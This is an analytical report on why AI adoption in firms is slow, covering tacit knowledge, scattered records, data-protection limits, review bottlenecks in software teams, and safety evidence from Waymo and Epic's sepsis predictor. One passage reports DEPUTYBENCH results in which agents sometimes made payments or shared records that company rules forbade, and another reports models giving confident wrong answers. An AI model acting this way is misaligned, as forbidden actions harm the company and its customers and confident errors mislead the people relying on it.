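An experiment at OpenAI gives more direct evidence, because it varied the context for the same tasks. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals grade GPT-5's work on realistic office assignments, then cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts, which left out details such as where to find a figure in the attached files or how to approach the problem. The experiment tested missing instructions more than missing records, and newer models may cope better. The main results come from prompts with full context, and the benchmark excludes tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge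 or personal data. High scores on the benchmark are therefore weak evidence that a model can do the same job inside a company.

Anthropic's later editions have better measures for this question than text length. In January, Anthropic (2026) began estimating how complex each task was and whether Claude succeeded at it, although Claude itself made the estimates. The June edition does not update the figure of 0.38, but it includes a survey that bears on unwritten knowledge.

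### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi distinguished explicit knowledge from tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) applies this distinction to AI agents that write software. An agent may program very well but have no information about a particular company's naming conventions or what it can safely install there. It then makes generic attempts that fail, and the error messages and corrections take up part of the limited amount of text it can work with at once.

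Much the same is true outside software. A company that wants a sales plan for an important client can give an AI system its customer database, but some of what matters is known only to the people who deal with that client.

For its June survey, Anthropic (2026) linked the answers of about 9,700 Claude users to records of their usage. People with at least 15 years' work experience put the share of their tasks that AI could do alone about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers have built up expertise that is specific to their situation and hard for AI to copy. They may also have different duties, such as managing people, or overrate how special their work is. The respondents were regular users who chose to answer, so they don't represent workers in general.

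A company can ask experienced staff to write down what they know, but this takes time, and they may not want to. Appel and colleagues think unwritten knowledge might make a worker more valuable alongside AI. If so, writing it down could make that worker easier to replace. Some of this knowledge is also hard to put into words. For example, a nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong before she can say why.

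### Records in too many places

Written records can be nearly as hard to use. For *Agentic AI in Industry*, Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about AI in software development. Interviewees repeatedly said that different teams kept requirements, designs, regulations and code in separate places. One company had linked its documents so that an AI system could search across them, but its staff still had to define in advance which sources were relevant to each kind of question. Another kept a searchable copy of its code and documents for its agents, but keeping it up to date took a lot of work.

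Some companies also used proprietary programming languages and hardware, for which there was little suitable training data. The most advanced deployment, in which several agents worked together on products for clients, was at a company that had put its data on one cloud platform and had few old systems. This is only one case, but it is consistent with Bresnahan's finding that earlier kinds of AI were adopted mainly by companies that had been digital from the start.

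Even a young software company may have a lot of preparation to do. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes how OpenAI built a system to answer employees' questions about company data. OpenAI had 70,000 datasets, many of them similar. Some tables counted people who used ChatGPT without logging in and others didn't, and one employee complained of spending "tons of time" working out which to use.

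OpenAI gave the agent several kinds of prepared information:

- the structure of each table and the queries that people had run on it before
- descriptions by experts of what the tables meant and where they could mislead
- explanations of how the company's code produced each table
- internal documents and messages
- corrections saved from earlier conversations

When prepared information was missing or out of date, the agent could also query the data directly. In one example, someone asked how many logged-in people had used ChatGPT's image generator each day for the past 30 days. The agent answered in 82 seconds with the saved corrections, but without them it still hadn't answered after almost 23 minutes. OpenAI chose this example, so the typical saving may be smaller. Another employee asked why use of a feature had dropped in December, and the agent traced the drop to a fault in how the company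 had been counting since November. Anyone with only the usage table would have reported a decline that may not have happened.

According to VentureBeat, two engineers built the agent, which now serves 4,000 employees. That count understates the work of preparing the data because it excludes the experts who described the tables. Xu and colleagues don't say how long the descriptions took or what the project cost. If experts described one dataset in ten and spent half an hour on each, they would have needed 3,500 hours, or about two years of one person's work. OpenAI also had advantages that most companies lack, including its own models and direct access to the code behind its data. A manufacturer with forty-year-old software from suppliers that no longer exist would probably need much longer.

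### Data that an organisation may not share

An organisation can have the records a model needs and still not be free to use them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation generally lets organisations use personal data only for purposes compatible with the one they collected it for, and only as much of it as the purpose requires. A hospital that wants to send patient records to an AI developer must establish a lawful basis for doing so, and usually needs a contract that restricts what the developer does with them. Tidying the records doesn't remove these restrictions. A legislature could remove them, but patients would lose some of the protection the rules provide.

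Trade secrets create a similar problem even where no privacy law applies. Several companies studied by Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues would not let sensitive information leave their premises, so they ran smaller models on their own computers. The companies could give these models more of their data, but the models were less capable than the large ones available over the internet.

Confidentiality rules also add to the context an agent needs. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests agents on office tasks such as making a payment or sharing a customer's record. Each task comes in versions where the company's records permit the action and versions where they forbid it, and the agent has to find the relevant records and decide whether to act. Across 12 models, agents behaved correctly in both situations 79.1% of the time. In the rest, they did something forbidden, failed to do something permitted, or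 both. A company that can't accept this error rate has to restrict what its agents can reach, which leaves them with less information for legitimate work.

### Outcomes that are rare or slow to appear

Programmers get outcome data quickly because they can run a program and its tests within minutes and see whether a change worked. In many other jobs, people learn the result late or not at all. This difference is probably one reason most of the uses that Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found were close to code.

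Suppose an insurer settles 20,000 claims a year with AI, and one decision in 5,000 leads to an expensive lawsuit two years later. The insurer can expect four lawsuits from each year's claims, or two if it improves the system enough to halve the risk. But even without the improvement, about one year in four would produce two or fewer by chance. The insurer would need several years of claims to be fairly confident that the change had helped, and another two years for the last lawsuits to arrive, by which time it would probably have replaced the model.

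Some mistakes leave no record. If the system wrongly refuses a claim and the customer gives up, the insurer has no sign that anything went wrong. More computing power won't produce the missing information. Insurers could gather it sooner by pooling their results, if competition and privacy law allow it. The problem is most serious where the rare outcome is a death, as in hospitals and on the roads.

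### Whether agents can gather the information themselves

An optimist could reply that companies don't need to prepare their data because a capable agent can search the old systems, read thousands of records and work out what they mean. Part of OpenAI's preparation supports this view. Its coding agent, Codex, does some of the work that people would otherwise have to do, reading the code behind important tables every day and writing explanations of the tables.

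Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026), in *Era by Eon*, tested the idea on an invented financial technology company with 250 customers, 3,000 support requests and 3,506 recorded calls. They first asked 27 questions whose rules were all written down, such as what percentage of customers of each size had an open urgent request. They then asked eight questions that depended on a fact the obvious record didn't show, asking each one three times.

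In one of these, the agent had to find the discount a customer was owed for poor service. The contract record listed 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month in which the customer made an urgent support request, up to 15. The customer had made such requests in four different months, so the cap applied and the right answer was 15%.

The four strongest models did as follows, with and without the ability to write and run code:

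| Model | Written rules, no code (of 27) | Written rules, with code (of 27) | Hidden facts, no code (of 24) | Hidden facts, with code (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not tested | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 24 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not tested | 25 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 22 | 1 | 2 |

Code made an enormous difference when the rules were written down, but none that the test could detect when they weren't. This is a bottleneck, because being able to process more records is very valuable only until the agent's problem is working out which record to trust.

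The two hardest questions required agents to choose between similar records using small clues, such as which of several renewal offers was still valid on the day the customer signed. The 12 combinations of model and software gave only one correct answer to these questions in a total of 72 attempts. The strongest models also made fewer searches on these questions than on the others and never declined to answer. They seem to have stopped at the first plausible record. This is worrying for a company that relies on them, because a confident wrong answer is harder to notice than a missing one.

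Still, the results are fairly encouraging for optimists. Claude Fable 5.1 without code answered correctly every time the clue was a remark on a call, and scored three times as high as Claude Sonnet 5 on hidden facts, though the two scored equally on written rules. Better models may therefore close much of the remaining gap without any work by the company. Gruenbaum and colleagues also think a short written list of facts new employees learn in their first weeks would help, but they haven't tested this.

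All the results come from one artificial company, and Gruenbaum and colleagues work for Eon, which developed the benchmark. They didn't measure how well people would do. The test was also easier than real work because the agents could read every system and the records always contained the evidence for each answer. Real companies restrict access, and some of their knowledge exists only in people's heads. Companies could record more meetings and calls to capture this knowledge, but they would then have more personal data to protect.

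Better agents should therefore first make scattered records less of an obstacle. They will help less with unrecorded knowledge or legally restricted data, and they can't look up outcomes that haven't happened yet.

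## Reorganising work and reviewing what AI produces

An AI system that has all the records it needs must still fit into the work around it. Somebody has to give it tasks, check the results and pass them on, and most firms set up these steps for work done by people. The telephone company AT&T, the largest American firm for most of the twentieth century, took decades to reorganise its work around a new machine. Almon Strowger invented a machine for connecting calls in 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978.

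### Why telephone operators were hard to replace

AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and was testing automatic switching by the early 1900s, but it was slow to adopt the technology. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023) used the company's archives to study why in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. They attribute much of the delay over the first thirty years to the many links between connecting calls and the rest of the business.

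Operators connected callers by plugging wires into a switchboard, but they also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped callers who had trouble. A machine that only connected calls would have left these other tasks undone. Callers in large cities asked for a number by the name of an exchange followed by four digits, and they couldn't enter a name on a dial that had only numerals, so AT&T added letters to the dial. It also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire its exchanges, teach the public to dial and get regulators to approve new prices.

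Automating only part of such a system can be worse than automating none of it. In a simplified version of Feigenbaum and Gross's model, suppose billing and switching together cost 80 cents per customer when people do both. Automating either one saves 15 cents, but pairing a machine with a manual process adds 20 cents. If the company automates only the switching, its cost rises to 85 cents. If it automates both, the cost falls to 50 cents, not counting the price of the machines.

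By 1917 the machines were about as fast and accurate as operators, and AT&T began recommending them for large cities. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, so a city with 45,000 telephones has more than a billion. Machines saved much less in small towns. Of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's data, 98% had at least begun to convert by 1940, compared with 7% of cities outside the top 500. Across AT&T's network, 32% of telephones were automatic by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The rest followed as the machines improved and towns grew, although copper shortages during the Second World War interrupted the conversion.

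Organisational obstacles therefore explain the thirty years before AT&T started better than the sixty years it took to finish. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a small firm can rent the same model as a large one and doesn't have to buy its own equipment, as switching required. But the small firm still has to prepare its records and retrain its staff, and it must spread the cost over less work.

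Conversion also changed who worked at the exchanges. Feigenbaum and Gross compared census records from 2,846 towns and smaller cities, 261 of which converted before the 1940 census. Conversion reduced the number of operators by nearly half and total telephone employment by about 30%, while the numbers of managers, service inspectors and mechanics grew. Each manager ended up supervising fewer people.

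AT&T was a regulated monopoly, and competition might have made it move faster. But Britain's state-run telephone service also took from 1912 to 1976, and Australia's took from 1912 to 1991.

### Computers and the right to decide

Early computers required similar changes. When the US Internal Revenue Service began processing tax returns by computer in the 1960s, it also introduced a new way of identifying taxpayers and moved work from local branches to central offices. Shops that bought barcode scanners in the 1970s needed inventory software and suppliers that labelled their packages.

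When firms adopted computers, the most valuable change in many of them was in who made decisions. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) summarises research, including a 2002 study by Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and the economist Lorin Hitt, which found that heavy spending on computers raised productivity only alongside reorganised workflows, new skills and more decentralised decisions. A likely reason is that a computer can give a branch manager information that only head office used to have, but the information is of little use if she still needs permission to act on it. Well-run firms may have been more likely both to buy computers and to delegate decisions, so it is hard to know how much delegation would help other firms.

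### When the checks between steps disappear

Another way to reorganise work around AI is to remove some of the checks. If a person checks what the AI has done after every step, each step that the AI takes over creates a new check. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, a firm can instead let AI do several consecutive steps, called a chain, and have a person check only the final result. If the result is wrong, the AI starts the chain again. The expected time a person spends on a chain is:

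time for one attempt ÷ (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)

Here each *q* is the AI's chance of getting one step right, and the time for one attempt covers giving the instructions and checking the result.

Suppose an analyst produces a monthly sales report by fetching the data, analysing it and writing it up. Each step takes her an hour by hand, while instructing the AI and checking its work takes 20 minutes per attempt. The AI always fetches the data and writes the report correctly, but it sometimes gets the analysis wrong. The analyst can do the analysis herself and use AI for the steps before and after it, or she can give the AI all three steps as one chain.

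| AI's success rate at the analysis | Analyst does the analysis | AI does all three steps | Faster option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 minutes | 200 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 20% | 100 minutes | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 25% | 100 minutes | 80 minutes | 80 minutes |
| 50% | 100 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 100 minutes | 22 minutes | 22 minutes |

Raising the AI's success rate from 10% to 20% saves no time, but raising it from 25% to 50% halves the time. A firm could therefore see little benefit from several years of better models and then a large benefit from the next one. (This is a different reason for sudden adoption from the one in Gans and Goldfarb's model, where workers do their remaining tasks better because they have more time.)

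At a success rate of 25%, the AI is worse than the analyst at the analysis step, because checking its attempts would take 80 minutes on average and she could do it herself in 60. The chain is still faster overall because it eliminates the other two checks. Estimates of AI's effect that compare people and machines one task at a time would miss this saving.

The order of the steps also affects how much time AI saves. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take five minutes by hand or one minute per attempt with AI. The AI always succeeds at the five easy steps but succeeds only 10% of the time at the five hard ones, so the hard steps are faster by hand on average. If easy and hard steps alternate, the job takes 30 minutes. If the five easy steps come first, the AI can do them all in a single one-minute attempt with one check, and the job takes 26 minutes. Firms can therefore save time by grouping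 the steps that AI does well.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* also tests the theory with data on which tasks people give to Claude. AI did fewer of the tasks suited to it in occupations where those tasks were scattered through the workflow, even when the share of such tasks was the same. However, a language model estimated the order of the tasks, so this result depends on how accurate those estimates were.

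The model's most optimistic assumption is that checking the final result of a chain of steps takes no longer than checking a single step and catches every mistake. An analyst who sees only a finished report might not notice that the AI used the wrong table. If she has to retrace its work to be sure, she loses much of the time saved.

### More code than people can review

If a firm keeps its checks, they may become the bottleneck. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds the changes to the main body of code.

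He and colleagues followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 who were active in at least three months, pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't reaching the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

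To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it. They allowed for anything that affected the whole company by comparing these changes with those of developers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. About 12% came at once, and the rest built up as developers used AI more.

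The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods gave an average gain from adoption of only 14–18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. They also consider the company close to a best case, since it placed no limit on spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code.

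Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The company coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

These shares imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, which is little more than the growth in the number of reviewers. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Each reviewer could read hardly any more code carefully than before, so a growing share of pull requests received no human review.

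There was no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss faults that take longer to appear and code that is hard to maintain. The results are therefore reassuring about the first few months but are much weaker evidence on whether AI can replace human reviewers. The company's target did not help settle that question because it counted merged pull requests regardless of how carefully anyone had read them.

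### From written code to software that people use

Work also remains after code is merged. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain from AI remains at later stages. They combined public records from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on the use of AI tools. In a sample of more than 100,000 developers, they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools.

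The table gives the estimated effect of adopting three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

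Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between writing code and releasing it. They use the way the gains shrink to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort put into the next. Their estimate comes from a single industry, but it is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for tasks across the economy.

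With an elasticity this low, extra code can help only a little. If 1% more code would at first raise the next stage's output by 0.5%, even unlimited code would raise that output by only 26%. This calculation holds people's effort at the later stages constant, so a company could do better by moving programmers from writing code to reviewing and releasing it.

The estimate also rests on the assumption that bottlenecks cause the gains to shrink. Some of the extra code may never have been worth releasing, in which case more reviewers would not have helped. Demirer and colleagues could measure quality only indirectly, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use.

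They also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Perhaps the additional apps were poor, or perhaps people had no time to discover them, in which case removing the review bottleneck would only have exposed another one among customers.

### How many people use AI, and how much

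Figures on AI adoption can seem to conflict because some count everyone with access to AI, others count frequent users, and others measure how much of the work AI does. ChatGPT's early growth, for example, showed how quickly people could get access to it but little about how they used it at work.

Software developers use AI far more than other workers do. Surveys cited by He and colleagues found that 90% of developers used AI in 2025 and over 70% used it daily in 2026. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) measured what share of code AI writes by training a program to recognise AI-written code and running it on over 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers.

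| | Software developers | US economy as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI at all | 90% (2025) | 17% of firms (March 2026) |
| Use AI daily | over 70% (2026) | 13% of workers (end of 2025) |
| Share of work done by AI | 29% of Python functions in the US | – |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. A firm can count as a user when only a few of its employees use AI, and a count of firms gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Some surveys also count older tools, such as machine vision, as AI. The 29% is an estimate of the share of code that looks machine-written, and newer coding agents have probably raised that share since.

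Even so, the gap between 70% and 13% in daily use is too large for definitions to explain most of it. The figures for developers and for ChatGPT suggest fast diffusion, while those for ordinary firms and workers suggest slower diffusion. Developers work in the field where it is easiest to give AI the records it needs and to test its output, so their lead is weak evidence that other occupations will adopt AI as quickly.

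Counting users also misses growth in how much each person uses AI and what that use costs. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Over the same period, pull requests per developer grew by a factor of only 1.7, so spending on the tool per pull request rose more than tenfold.

### Changing the firm or adding an AI colleague

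Many economists conclude from this history that firms will have to reorganise before they benefit from AI. An alternative view is that AI will soon work like a remote colleague. It would take instructions in ordinary language, use the same documents as everyone else and return its work to the same manager, so the firm would not have to reorganise.

Some coding agents already fit this description. Demirer and colleagues note that a developer can assign a task to GitHub's agent in the same way as to a human collaborator. Valuable technologies don't always require reorganisation. Feigenbaum and Gross's examples include hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted quickly where it suited local conditions, and antibiotics, which spread rapidly without much change in how doctors worked. AT&T adapted a machine to its customers' habits in a small way by putting letters on the telephone dial.

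Firms would also have a stronger reason to use an AI system that could do a whole job than one that could do only one task. The essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* by aleximas describes a firm that could spend $10 million to automate one task. If the job has 19 other tasks that still need a person, the firm keeps paying the worker. If that task is the only one left, the firm saves the whole salary, which might justify the expense.

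However, an AI colleague that can join a firm without any reorganisation also has to work within the firm's existing limits. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI agents submitted pull requests just as people did, and the reviewers could not keep up. Several hundred fast human programmers would have caused much the same problem. The gain from AI was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. This resembles the difference between new electric mills and converted ones, although the newer code also used more modern technology, which may be easier for AI to work with.

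The gains at this company may have kept growing because developers needed months of practice, in which case other firms will need them too. Or the models may have been improving, in which case firms that start later can expect larger gains from the beginning. He and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by looking for jumps in output after new models came out. But when they repeated the test with an invented release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they could not tell the explanations apart.

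For now, the remote-colleague view is more convincing about how easily a firm can start using AI than about how much it will gain. Managers usually check a new employee's work less as she proves reliable, and they could do the same with AI. This would ease the review bottleneck without any formal reorganisation, except where mistakes could be dangerous enough to require safety approval. But a company may replace its model several times a year, and a good record with one version is weaker evidence about the next version than about that one. If AI comes to fit firms as they are, the gains in old code should catch up with those in new code, and releases should start to rise nearly as fast as commits.

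## Proving and approving AI where failure causes harm

A manager can decide how far to trust an AI system with routine work by watching how often it makes mistakes. When one mistake could kill someone, she instead needs assurance before anyone relies on the system. Assurance is the evidence and procedures that show the system is safe enough for a given use. It is a complementary input because the same model is worth more with it, but a more capable model doesn't come with more assurance. A system that makes a fatal error once in 10,000 cases and one that makes it once in a million would probably both get through 1,000 test cases without a mistake, so the test wouldn't distinguish them.

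### How many trials a safety claim needs

Suppose a hospital wants to show that a model misses a dangerous drug combination less than once in *N* prescriptions. If the model missed exactly one in *N*, its chance of getting *n* prescriptions right in a row would be (1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ. The hospital needs a run so long that such a model would have only a 5% chance of completing it:

(1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1/*N*). The top of this fraction is about −3. When *N* is large, the bottom is very close to −1/*N*, so:

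*n* ≈ 3*N*

To show with 95% confidence that the model misses fewer than one in 10,000, the hospital needs about 30,000 prescriptions without a miss. At five minutes each, a pharmacist would need about 2,500 hours to check them.

Good systems often fail this test. A model ten times safer than the target has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 3*N* trials, and if that happens, the hospital has to run more trials. The last column of this table applies the rule to deaths on American roads.

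| Failures seen | Trials needed | Miles needed to show a death rate below the human one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0*N* | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7*N* | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3*N* | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8*N* | 711 million |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, or one for every 92 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles, about three times that distance.

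Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were safer than people. If they caused 20% fewer deaths, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Larger improvements are much easier to detect. If the cars caused 80% fewer deaths, 578 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they were safer.

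The rule holds only if the test cases resemble real ones and someone notices every failure. Results from thirty thousand prescriptions on a surgical ward are weak evidence of how a system will handle children's doses. Testers can cover more situations with simulations or deliberately chosen hard cases, as Kalra and Paddock recommend, but they then have to show that the simulation behaves like the real world.

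### Evidence from robotaxis

No company can drive hundreds of millions of miles before it opens for business, so most of the evidence has to come from carrying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has gone furthest. It reported in September that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas, the cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured someone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

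This distance is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but it doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock's figure requires that no deaths occur over those miles, and Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. Their calculation also uses the human death rate on all American roads, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways.

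The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's more detailed figures run to March 2026 and cover 220.6 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 50 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had about three. A count this small depends partly on chance, but a system that averaged more than nine such crashes over the same distance would rarely have had as few as three.

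| Crashes that injured someone, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.70 | 7.25 | 90% |
| Phoenix | 0.57 | 2.03 | 72% |
| Los Angeles | 0.91 | 2.42 | 62% |
| All five areas | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate varied far less between cities than the human benchmark did, so the size of the reduction depends heavily on how Waymo estimated the benchmark. The company raised its count of human injury crashes to allow for the 32% that drivers don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction would still be about 73%. Waymo also adjusted for where its cars drive within each city but not for the time of day, and none of the cities has much snow.

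Insurance claims give similar results. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles with nine property damage claims and two injury claims. These were reductions of 88% and 92% compared with all human-driven vehicles, and of 86% and 90% compared with recent models with modern safety features. Waymo worked on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it was not fully independent.

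*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that outsiders can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage. The paper instead compares the kinds of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have, which requires no mileage data and covers every company that reports crashes to the US regulator. Its results are consistent with Waymo's largest crash reductions, which are at intersections, but they can't show whether any other company's cars are safe.

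Waymo's record is therefore good evidence that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on city streets in mild weather. The technology took over two decades to get this far, but the service has grown quickly since. The total distance driven rose from 171 million miles at the end of 2025 to over 270 million six months later, and by July 2026 anyone could hail a Waymo car in more than ten cities. The company still enters each new city in stages, first with a specialist in the car, then with employees as passengers, and finally with the public.

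### What an update does to old evidence

Waymo's total combines miles driven by different versions of its software. If a new version brakes later at junctions, the millions of miles that older versions drove are weaker evidence about the new one. A human driver's habits change slowly, but Jang describes each software release as a discontinuous change in the risk that an insurer covers.

How soon a company would notice a bad update depends on how common the harm is. Waymo's cars drove about 3.8 million miles a week in the spring of 2026. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 15 crashes that injure someone over that distance, while Waymo's cars have about three. An update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers would therefore show up in the injury figures within a week or two. But even at the average human death rate, the fleet would have only about one death every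 24 weeks. A new version that doubled a low death rate could be replaced before anyone had enough data to detect the increase.

Insurers already have a method for deciding how much weight to give a short record. In the simplest version of Jang's model, an insurer setting a price for one city combines that city's own crash rate with the average for other cities. The weight on the city's own record is:

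*Z* = *cτ*² ÷ (*cτ*² + 1)

Here *c* is the number of crashes on record and *τ* is roughly the proportion by which risk differs between cities. If cities differ by about 10% (*τ* = 0.1), a city with 100 crashes gets a weight of 0.5. If only ten of those crashes happened since the latest release and the insurer ignores the rest, the weight falls to 0.09. Jang's full model keeps the older crashes but counts them less when versions differ more. Using 648 Waymo crashes in four cities, he estimated weights of only 0.12–0.46, even with all versions combined.

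Once the hospital's pharmacist has checked 30,000 prescriptions, the hospital can run every new version of its prescription model on them in a few hours. Waymo can't reuse a recorded drive as easily, because other drivers would have reacted differently to a car that drove differently. But if the developer sees the hospital's test cases and tunes the model to them, a perfect score no longer shows how the model would do on new patients. The cases also can't reveal kinds of failure they don't contain.

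### Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety already severely limits how fast AI spreads in high-stakes work, and they expect its spread there to stay slow. One reason is that testing can hurt people, so developers of a self-driving car must limit how fast they expand each round of testing, whereas a chess program can play millions of games against itself in hours. Another is that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restrict who can sell a finished product and for what uses.

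Waymo's history is good evidence for the first reason. Narayanan and Kapoor support the second with their earlier review of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is harder to foresee how a complicated model will fail. That is plausible, but agencies may also have kept the old methods because they were cheap or because newer ones predicted little better.

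Their main example of such a failure is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software for many American hospitals, released it in 2018. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the program looked accurate on old records. On a ward, however, an alert that comes after the antibiotics is of little use, because the doctor already suspects sepsis. In practice, the program missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

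Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model scored a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76–83% in its fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

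The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that validation is difficult, but it is poor evidence that safety slows adoption, because hundreds of hospitals were already using the program when that study came out. The program was a form of regression, a family of methods that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as simple and interpretable. Using a simple model did not prevent the mistake, which was in the choice of data.

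### What happened to the sepsis predictor

At other hospitals, the same program's score on the same measure ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the program did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A good result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the program would work well at another.

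Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, which makes it harder to inspect than the first, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They set each version's alarm threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

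| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a sepsis patient above another patient | 65–84% of the time | 82–92% of the time |
| Flagged patients who develop sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version was better at every site. Its predictions also no longer seem to just reflect what doctors already suspected. Its accuracy fell only slightly when Wong and colleagues excluded predictions made after a doctor had ordered antibiotics or a relevant test.

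Most of its alarms are still false, because sepsis is uncommon. Of every 1,000 patients in the analysis at MetroHealth in Cleveland, about 18 developed sepsis. The program flagged 11 of them, but it also flagged about 40 patients who never developed it.

The 60% also overstates how many cases the program would catch. The analysis left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. With them included, the program would have warned of about 42% of cases there. These figures don't measure whether the warnings save lives, which depends on what doctors do with them.

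A hospital also can't copy another's settings. Michigan had to set the alarm threshold at a score of 14 out of 100 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more patients. Each hospital therefore needs its own test, which takes staff and months of records.

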